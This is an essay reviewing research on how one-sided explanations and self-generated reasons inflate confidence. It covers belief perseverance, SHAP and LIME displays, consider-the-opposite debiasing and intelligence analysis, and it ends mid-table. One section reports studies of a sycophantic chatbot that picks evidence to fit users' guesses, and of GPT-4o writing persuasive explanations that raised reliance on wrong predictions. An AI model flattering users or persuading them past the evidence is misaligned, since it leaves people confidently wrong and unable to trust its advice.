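An explanation can inflate confidence even when it leaves out no evidence. Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it. Koehler argues that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. In his account, this leads them to see the problem in terms of that hypothesis and give less weight to alternatives.

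*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) showed that such a belief can outlast the evidence for it. Sixty Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure. Half read that the successful firefighter took risks and the other was cautious, and half read the reverse. A third of the students wrote an explanation of the pattern and then learned that the researchers had invented both cases. Another third learned this without writing an explanation, and the rest did neither.

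All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. Each student's score was the percentage for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones, so a higher score meant a stronger belief that risk-taking goes with success. Among students who still trusted the cases, average scores differed by 81 points between those who had seen the risk-taker succeed and those who had seen the risk-taker fail. This difference should have disappeared among students who knew the cases were fake, but it was still 36 points for those who had written no explanation and 68 for those who had written one.

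Either pattern is easy to explain. Students who had seen the risk-taker succeed wrote about brave firefighters rescuing people from burning buildings, and the others wrote about firefighters who weighed the dangers before acting. One student warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about a fake case might remind someone of a real reason to believe the pattern. But the two groups came to opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong.

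This experiment had only ten students in each condition. It also had no group that wrote an explanation and kept trusting the cases, so it shows that explaining helps a belief survive but doesn't show that explaining strengthens it. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, which used the same kind of firefighter cases, proposes that people believe whichever side's causal arguments come to mind more easily. After a one-sided explanation, those will probably be the arguments they have just heard.

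The students in the firefighter study wrote their own explanations, but a patient receives one from the doctor, and the evidence on received explanations is more mixed. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 experiment by L. Y.-S. Wong in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods, some with their real results and some with the opposite ones. People found results more obvious when an explanation came with them.

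Munnich and colleagues found that reading an explanation of a study's result did not reliably make people more confident that a repeat of the study would find the same thing. They gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, such as one on whether television delays toddlers' speech. Some people learned only the result, some also read an explanation of it, and some learned neither. Only one of eight comparisons showed a clear difference, and in that one, people who had received the result without an explanation were the most confident.

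The design may have hidden an effect. Before giving their ratings, all participants had to explain how the study could have come out differently, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. Participants who didn't know the result also had to say why it might have happened, so every group had some explanation of it in mind.

### Omission and biased reading in the same reader

If Koehler is right that assuming a hypothesis changes how people evaluate evidence, a one-sided explanation might both hide D and E and make the reader judge them more harshly on seeing them later. The reader in the earlier example, who gives D and E only half their weight, ends at 0.86 instead of 0.62. That half weight is an assumption for illustration, not an experimental result.

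The table separates the two faults. Moving down a column corrects the omission, and moving from right to left corrects the biased reading.

| What the reader has to go on | Opposing findings at full weight | Opposing findings at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, with no thought of the rest | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A, B and C, with a guess of 1/4 for each missing finding | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| All five findings | 0.62 | 0.86 |

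The top row is the same in both columns because a reader who never thinks of the opposing findings has nothing to discount. An experiment that compares one-sided with two-sided explanations can therefore show that people benefit from seeing the missing evidence without showing whether they read it fairly. To find that out, the researchers need to know what a fair reading would produce, which here is 0.62.

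Presenting both sides restored half of the opposing weight for the half-weight reader, but removed less than a third of the error in that reader's probability, because the same weight of evidence changes a probability less when the probability is already close to 1. Over many such patients, this reader's Brier score would average about 0.30, which is better than the 0.36 of someone who saw only A, B and C, but worse than the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time. A doctor who gave D and E half their proper weight and treats above 75% would still treat. The doctor's estimate would fall below 75% only if the doctor gave D and E at least 77% of their proper weight.

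Some readers revise their views when they see the missing evidence. In the school experiment, half of the one-sided readers then read the three arguments they had missed. About two-thirds of them kept their original recommendation, but enough switched to bring the group's share in favour of merging close to that of people who had read everything at once. The group's average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to stick to their first recommendation. They suggest that people changed their minds easily because nobody had strong views about a fictional school, whereas many people do about the death penalty.

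An average of 0.86 could also come from readers who responded very differently. Most of Enke's consistent participants either took full account of the hidden numbers or ignored them. If about 70% of the people who saw all five findings ignored D and E and the rest weighed them properly, their average would be about 0.86. Showing both sides would then have fully corrected about 30% of them and had no effect on the others.

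## Machine explanations that defend a recommendation

Software that recommends a diagnosis or a price usually gives the same kind of explanation that the doctor gave the arteritis patient. It produces an answer and then lists the evidence for that answer.

LIME and SHAP generate many of these explanations. Both methods present a prediction as a sum, starting from the prediction for an average case and adding or subtracting an amount for each feature of the case at hand. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) gives the example of a program that estimates apartment prices, where a SHAP value of +500 for "balcony" means the balcony adds $500 to the estimate.

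LIME finds these amounts by making slightly altered copies of the case, running the program on them and fitting a simple formula to the results, with the closest copies counting most. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the prediction when added, and averages those changes. Suppose a program adds $600 to its estimate for an apartment with a balcony, a terrace or both. If an apartment has both, whichever feature is added first is credited with the whole $600 and the other with nothing, so each averages $300. If the program had no data on terraces, the balcony would be credited with all $600. An important feature can therefore rank lower because the credit is split between it and similar features.

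A full SHAP list includes the features that count against the prediction, but showing only part of the list can leave them out. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes a program at a European public employment agency that rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors saw the six features that had raised the rating most if the risk was rated high, the six that had lowered it most if it was rated low, and three of each if it was rated medium.

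In the five-finding example, a display of the three findings that most favour the disease shows A, B and C. A display of the three findings with the largest weights in either direction shows E, A and either B or D, whose weights are equal in size. The second display takes up no more of the screen than the first.

Counsellors may also mistake the factors in these lists for causes of long-term unemployment. For example, "aged over 56" under a high-risk rating shows only that age affected the program's output. Wan and colleagues warn that the wording invites this mistake.

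### Reasons in prose

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. The prompts asked for the prediction first and then an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of 320 participants then judged 20 profiles. A quarter of the participants saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw explanations in one of the three styles.

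People who read neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw predictions alone. Persuasive explanations had a less certain effect, and reliance seemed to taper off with those written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. No style of explanation made people's answers noticeably more accurate.

People can follow the model more often without becoming more accurate, even though it was right roughly 70% of the time. With two possible answers, accuracy stays the same if they follow it 3 percentage points more often when it is right and 7 points more often when it is wrong. An exploratory breakdown suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. That breakdown wasn't part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

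### Why this and not that

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary explanations, which they call "unilateral", fail to address what the user was thinking. They propose contrastive explanations instead, in which the program predicts which answer the user is likely to prefer and explains why its own answer is better.

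They tested this on 628 people who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62 and inactive, enjoys indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out anything on which the two exercises are equal.

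That concession makes the contrastive explanation less one-sided than the ordinary one. But it still omits any drawback that pilates and resistance training share, as well as the other five exercises. If swimming were the best choice, Natalie's adviser would learn nothing about it from this comparison.

Whenever the program was wrong in this experiment, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose and compare it with the next most likely wrong exercise. Over-reliance was 58% with either explanation. People who saw a wrong recommendation chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without help.

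The 58% probably overstates how many people the program misled, since some of them would have picked such a popular wrong answer anyway. The comparison between the two explanations is still fair because both groups saw the same kind of error. We can't tell from it what would happen if the rival answer were right, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing that next.

Another group chose an exercise before seeing the program's recommendation and an explanation of why it was better than their own choice. Earlier studies had found that choosing first reduces over-reliance, but over-reliance in this group was 59%. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation that addressed the person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first.

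Contrastive explanations did teach people more. On later questions without help, people who had seen them got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had any help. These figures are adjusted for how well people did at the start. Someone who learns why flexibility matters can apply that knowledge to the next case, even if they were too trusting on this one.

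### Less reading when the program agrees

All of these designs depend on people reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) initially assumed that people would, but dropped that assumption after looking at their data. Their 283 participants used grades, debts and family background to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw a program's suggestion and then chose again. Most participants also saw which features had influenced the program, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

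In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. They took about half as long when the program agreed with them as when it disagreed. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to pick the wrong answer to show they were reading. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. However, they had less reason to read closely in this case, because it was the easiest of the set and the program had agreed with everyone's first choice.

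Skimming an explanation you agree with is partly sensible. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the program was right in 11 of the 15 cases. If the program's errors were unrelated to people's, it would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where it agreed with the person and 41% of those where it disagreed, so it makes sense for someone with limited time to spend more of it on the disagreements. But agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right when people and programs make the same mistakes, as in the exercise experiment.

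When the program disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive, especially for people who had no experience with AI. Those people switched 77% of the time when the program was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all participants, final choices were right 72.3% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every suggestion.

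Like Edwards and Smith's students, these participants spent longer on what they disagreed with. The students used the time to come up with refutations, but Spillner's participants often gave in. Reading times alone can't show whether someone is looking for flaws or being persuaded.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) also measured confidence. Their 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis and connected it to the symptoms in two or three sentences. It agreed with the participant half the time and contradicted them the other half, regardless of which diagnosis was more plausible.

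| | Voice agreed | Voice disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see the confidence figures as a sign of confirmation bias, because agreement raised confidence far more than disagreement lowered it. They acknowledge that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, could explain the switching, but think it alone would not produce such lopsided changes in confidence.

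The confidence figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because an even-handed person would also report a large rise after the voice agreed with them and a small fall after it disagreed. Suppose someone gives their first choice a 60% chance and the other two diagnoses 20% each. They think the voice is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the wrong answers. If it agrees with them, their confidence should rise to about 88%. If it disagrees, they should switch to its diagnosis, with a confidence of about 54%. The fall is small because they are now rating a different diagnosis.

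The people who kept their diagnosis after the voice contradicted them are a better test, and their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. This small drop might reflect bias, or these people may have trusted the voice least to begin with, since they had just decided not to follow it. The study offers stronger evidence that people accept agreement quickly and become more confident, which is worrying if both they and the program are wrong.

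### What people keep from an explanation

Bauer and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's decisions after they stop seeing them. They had 607 people decide whether to lend money to strangers on the basis of ten traits, such as how patient or competitive the borrower was. Participants judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 new ones with a program's predictions, then the original ten without help again. Some also saw a LIME explanation with each prediction, which showed how all ten traits had counted for or against repayment.

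Before seeing any explanations, people thought that very competitive borrowers were less likely to repay. The explanations supported this belief, and afterwards people gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as before. They had relied most on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen, but went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone.

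The explanations also made people worse at the task. In the last round, people who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. Much of the difference involved very competitive borrowers. When the program predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without explanations. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so people who saw it listed as a bad sign and marked the borrower down for it were counting it twice.

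In a second study, 153 property professionals estimated how much features such as a balcony added to an apartment's price, before and after seeing SHAP values. Their estimates moved towards the SHAP values about 50% more strongly when the SHAP values and their initial estimates pointed in the same direction. Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would respond the same way whether or not the explanation agreed with them. This standard is too strict, since disagreement can be a fair reason to trust an unfamiliar source less. The lending study is better evidence of a mistake because people lost money as a result.

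Wan and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence among the employment counsellors, who were making real assessments. Three job centres received explanations and three did not. Counsellors either kept the program's risk rating or overrode it, and said how confident they were. Explanations that listed features that strongly influenced the counsellors' own judgements made them relatively more confident. Only six centres took part, but Wan and colleagues argue that differences between them are unlikely to explain the result.

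An explanation that contradicts the reader's beliefs can also lead to worse decisions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect among employment counsellors when the explanation displayed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. The paper proposes that the conflicting feature draws attention away from other relevant ones. Asymmetric scrutiny could therefore do harm even when readers accept the unwelcome point, because they have thought less about everything else.

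### When a chatbot defends the user's answer

So far, the program has defended its own answer, but chatbots often defend the user's answer, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied its effects in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule in this version was that all three numbers are even.

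The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a number sequence, stated their best guess at the rule and rated how likely that guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2, 4, 6. The chatbot chose the next two, following instructions that differed between groups. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the real rule.

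| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of people found the rule.

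Confirming examples clearly raised confidence and disconfirming ones lowered it. Their effect on discovery is much less certain, because the difference between discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance. Random sequences led to discovery far more often than either. More people dropped out of that group, which may inflate its result a little, but not by enough to explain a fivefold advantage over the chatbot without instructions. People who learn that their guess is wrong still don't seem to know what to guess next. For example, someone who sees 2, 8, 14 can switch to "even numbers that go up by the same amount" and still be wrong.

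Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence without assuming any bias in the user. Suppose that after seeing 2, 4, 6, a user gives an 80% chance to the narrow rule "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance to the broad rule "any even numbers". Sequences drawn from the narrow rule always go up by two, and suppose that those drawn from the broad rule do so 10% of the time. Another sequence going up by two is then ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and raises the user's belief in that rule from 80% to about 98%.

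This is the right response if the chatbot draws its sequences from the true rule. The broad rule is true, so 90% of the time the next sequence would not go up by two, and the user would immediately discard the narrow rule. But a sycophantic chatbot draws from whichever rule the user has guessed. A user who guesses the narrow rule will always see a sequence that goes up by two, and will become 98% confident in the rule whether or not it is true.

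Suppose there are many such users, and 80% guess the narrow rule while 20% guess the broad one. Everyone in the first group ends up 98% sure of the narrow rule. In the second group, a tenth happen to see a sequence going up by two and also end up 98% sure of it, while the rest drop to zero. Most users are now more confident, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth, because its average belief in the narrow rule is still about 80% (0.98 × 0.82).

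The same cancellation works for any set of rules. If users guess each rule as often as they believe it, a sycophantic chatbot will produce a sequence *d* with overall probability *p*(*d*), which is also the number that Bayes's rule divides by. So the average belief in a rule *h* after seeing a sequence is

Σ [*p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. The result is just the belief people had before.

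The user is wrong only about how the sequences were chosen. A user who knew that the chatbot would pick a sequence to fit their guess would give it a likelihood ratio of 1, because the chatbot would have shown it under either rule. The user's mistake is the same as treating A, B and C as an unselected sample of the findings, except that here the evidence is selected to fit the listener's opinion instead of the explainer's. Users can therefore become overconfident in a belief by asking for more evidence, even when all of it is true.

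Number puzzles have low stakes, and few people hold strong beliefs about them. Batista and Griffiths point out that firmer beliefs might be harder to shift, but that chatbots might also agree with users more readily on sensitive subjects.

### When checking is cheap

The strongest evidence in favour of ordinary explanations comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice have often decided that checking it isn't worth the effort. Checking takes time and thought, and its benefit depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong and how much a wrong answer matters. In earlier experiments, reading the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check.

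They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which were 50 by 50 squares and slow to solve by hand. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" gave the same route but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than a suggestion with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

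Over-reliance was also lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a reliable check is worth 10 cents on average at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so people paid one cent had less reason to check.

These results show that explanations don't always make people too trusting. They also help explain why Spillner's participants spent less time on explanations when the program agreed with them and an error seemed less likely. But people may still need a long time to check an explanation they can read quickly. Buçinca's contrastive explanations covered only the differences between two exercises, and over-reliance was the same as with ordinary explanations.

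In the mazes, whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation contained proof of the error, because the suggested route went through a wall. Explanations of most uncertain decisions contain no such proof. Someone who sees only A, B and C could verify each finding in seconds, with any errors highlighted in blue, and would still be far too sure of the disease. They need to check whether anything counts against the diagnosis, and a list of reasons for it doesn't make that easier. Miller's proposed alternative shows the evidence for and against each option, so the reader would at least see D and E.

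## Asking people to weigh reasons against their own view

Psychologists have also tried to correct biased reading directly. They keep the evidence the same but give readers a task, such as writing down a reason they might be wrong.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Volunteers in Oregon chose an answer to each of ten questions and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. For ten more questions, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated each reason's strength.

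| | No reasons | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Without the grid, these 68 people had a Brier score barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The rise in correct answers with the grid could be due to chance, but the improvements in overconfidence and the Brier score were statistically significant.

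The grid asked for reasons of every kind, so this result doesn't show which kind helped. In a second experiment, 200 people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. The calibration score in the table is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right, so zero is perfect.

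| Reason written | Overconfidence without and with it | Calibration score without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Only the contradicting reasons produced a statistically significant improvement in calibration. Koriat and colleagues infer that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so writing one down adds nothing. The supporting group also did extra work but didn't improve significantly, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

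Koriat and colleagues had also expected one reason of each kind to help. They noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones, and suggest that even one supporting reason may be enough to lead people to think in its favour. Another 44 people who listed a reason for each answer before choosing showed no improvement either. But the calibration scores in the table improved by the same 0.006 whether people wrote a contradicting reason alone or one of each, so it is far from certain that adding a supporting reason spoils the benefit.

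The strength ratings from the first experiment show a more serious limit. People were more confident when they had rated the first reason for their chosen answer as strong (a correlation of 0.66), but the strength of the reasons they had written against it was unrelated to their confidence. So the exercise seems to have made people less sure in general, without making them especially unsure when the case against their answer was strong. Similarly, a reader of the five findings might lower every estimate by a few points, whatever D and E are. This helps people who are overconfident on average, but they can do it without weighing the evidence.

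### Being fair and imagining the opposite result

Most of these volunteers probably cared little about the Sabines. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people judged new evidence on social issues, the setting in which the 1979 death penalty study had found biased ratings. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite. According to Axt and To (2024) in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the second group asked themselves whether they would have had the same opinion of a study's quality if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

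Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did, and it did so again in a second experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The comparison helps rule out that participants were merely trying to please the researchers, since an instruction to be unbiased makes it even more obvious what the researchers want.

An instruction to be fair probably does little because people who criticise an unwelcome study usually think they are being fair already. Their criticisms may be valid, in which case rechecking them won't reveal a problem. The bias is that they judge the study differently from how they would have judged one that agreed with them, and they won't notice this unless something makes them imagine that other study. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might dismiss the study of neighbouring states because other pairs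 of states could have given a different result. That objection would have been just as valid if the study had found deterrence, so the supporter can ask whether they would have thought of it then.

The question also helps keep people from counting their doubts about a source twice, the mistake that moved someone from 0.9 to 0.85 instead of 0.79 in the earlier example. If they would rate the source the same whichever way the report came out, that rating must be the one they held before hearing it, so they give the report its proper weight.

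However, consistent ratings can still be bad. Someone who is too harsh or too easy on every study can truthfully say that the result made no difference to their ratings.

Axt and To call considering the opposite a widely successful strategy, but many of the successes they list involve other biases, such as anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but made no clear difference to their rating for service. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (2025) found that people trained to think in opposites were more successful at the kind of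 number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used. These studies support the general idea, but they don't repeat the 1984 experiments, which remain the main evidence that the prompt works better than an appeal to fairness.

### Which alternative, and how many

The alternative people consider doesn't have to be the opposite of their own view. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave 307 students descriptions of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, each of whom had made two risky choices and two cautious ones. Each student then explained why one or two of three possibilities might be true: risk-taking goes with success, it goes with failure, or risk-taking and success are unrelated. All of them then rated the relationship from 1 to 13, where 7 meant no relationship and higher numbers meant that risk-takers do better.

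Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2. Explaining why risk-taking might help raised the average to 10.1, and explaining why it might hurt lowered it to 5.9. Students who explained two possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained and in whichever order. A second explanation therefore returned ratings to about where they would have been with no explanation at all, even when students only explained why there might be no relationship.

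In one study, 548 students read about two fictional school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained a possible result of their next game. Explaining a convincing Norwood win made students favour Norwood in their predictions. That bias disappeared if they also explained a Medway win, as one would expect, but also if they explained a *close* Norwood win. The facts these students remembered still favoured Norwood, so a more balanced memory of the evidence can't be why the bias disappeared.

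Hirt and Markman think that explaining a second outcome shows people that the first was not inevitable, and prompts them to imagine others for themselves. The firefighter study fits this account, because when students justified their ratings, those who had explained two possibilities mentioned the remaining one about as often as those who had been asked to explain it. In a last experiment, explaining an alternative reduced the bias only when the alternative was plausible.

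The researchers had created all the biases in these experiments just a few minutes earlier. A second explanation undid the effect of the first but didn't change the beliefs people had brought with them. Students who had explained nothing thought that risk-taking helped a little, and so did students who had explained two possibilities.

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that listing ten alternatives helped less than listing fewer against hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable. They had 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told most of the students which side had won, varying the winner, and asked some of those students to list ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed beforehand.

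| Students | Average probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and had to list 2 thoughts | 54% |
| Knew, and had to list 10 thoughts | 68% |

Students asked to list ten thoughts about how the war could have gone differently listed almost nine on average, and ended up with more hindsight bias than students who listed none. They also found the task much harder than students asked to list two. Sanna and colleagues argue that people took the difficulty as a sign that the war couldn't have gone many other ways. Students asked to list two thoughts showed slightly less hindsight bias than those who listed none, but the difference could be chance.

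Difficulty finding reasons against a view can be evidence for it. A specialist who searches thoroughly for signs against arteritis and finds hardly any should become more confident of the diagnosis. But most people would struggle to list ten ways an unfamiliar war could have ended differently, whether or not the result was inevitable, so their difficulty has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change their minds. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, in which people listed 4 or 12 thoughts about a football game or the 2000 US presidential election, suggests that people can allow for this. Listing 12 thoughts increased hindsight bias, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

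There are reasons to doubt this explanation of the backfire, which comes from research on "ease of retrieval", the idea that people judge by how easily examples come to mind. In the original 1991 study, people asked to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people asked for six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, analysed 142 papers on the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that their analysis didn't fully correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and that this bias could account for all 200 significant findings. In 2021, Groncki and colleagues ran four studies of the effect, including a repeat of the original with 661 people. The longer task felt harder in three of the four, but they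 found no evidence that it changed people's judgements.

None of this directly tests the hindsight result, which appeared in both of Sanna's experiments. But those experiments had 135 students in total, and a much larger study failed to support the proposed mechanism. Asking for one or two reasons avoids the possible problem and takes less time. When Koriat and colleagues asked for every reason people could think of, people gave about three per question.

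### A table of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts face the same problem with far more evidence than a trivia question involves. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to help analysts avoid settling on a favourite too early. They list all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

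Suppose a country has moved troops to its neighbour's border, and an analyst has to say why.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff to win concessions | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops have moved to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Field hospitals are stocking blood | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The army has not called up reservists | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
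| The government has made no demands | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The troop movement fits all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help distinguish between them, much like headache in the arteritis example. But it is the most striking item, and an analyst who expects an invasion would probably mention it first. Working across the rows makes it easy to see when evidence fits every hypothesis, which is probably the method's best feature.

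The count at the bottom is less useful, because it ignores how strongly each item counts against a hypothesis. Blood doesn't keep for long, so an army might rarely stock it for an exercise. Suppose stocked blood is ten times as probable before an invasion as before an exercise, while the lack of a call-up is twice as probable before an exercise. If the other two items are equally probable either way, and the items are independent, the evidence favours invasion over exercise by 5 to 1, although the table scores them equally. The table also omits how common each event is. If exercises happen 20 times as often as invasions, an exercise is still four times as likely after this evidence. Some versions of the method let analysts enter stronger marks for stronger inconsistencies, which recovers some of the missing information.

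Trials with analysts have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that the method reduced confirmation bias on a complex case, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in it didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

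A likely weakness is that the marks depend on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who already expects an invasion can decide that the missing reservists are consistent with one, because the government would want to keep its plans quiet. Filling in the table requires the analyst to consider that item under every hypothesis, but doesn't ensure that they judge it fairly.

In a 2008 experiment, Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman instead changed how the evidence was displayed. Twenty-seven naval trainee analysts and reservists worked through cases with equal amounts of evidence for and against a hypothesis. They assessed the evidence, selected the items they thought mattered and ranked them by importance. Sometimes they worked from text and sometimes from a graphical layout that showed how far each item supported or conflicted with the hypothesis.

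The analysts selected too much supporting evidence in every condition, but the graphical layout made their selections significantly more balanced. Showing them other analysts' assessments did not. Across the experiment, they tended to rank the most supportive items as the most important, so even with the layout they continued to confuse how important a piece of evidence was with how well it fitted the hypothesis. Koriat's volunteers similarly wrote down reasons against their answers but then based their confidence on the supporting reasons.

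### Writing a counter-argument or reading one

Most of these exercises leave readers to come up with the other side themselves, which people find hard. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The calibration result held up when those people were included, but a method is less useful if one in six people can't or won't follow it.

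Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared writing counter-arguments with reading them. Their 366 participants read an invented study claiming that risk-taking firefighters do better, and then learned that it was fake. The researchers analysed the 251 who still believed the claim to some extent. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view and was given one example. Another read three such arguments and took time to think about them and any others. A third read a short text about how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, and a fourth filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table gives each group's average belief on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking has nothing to do with success.

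| | At the start | After the fake study | After learning it was fake | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counter-arguments | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read counter-arguments | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
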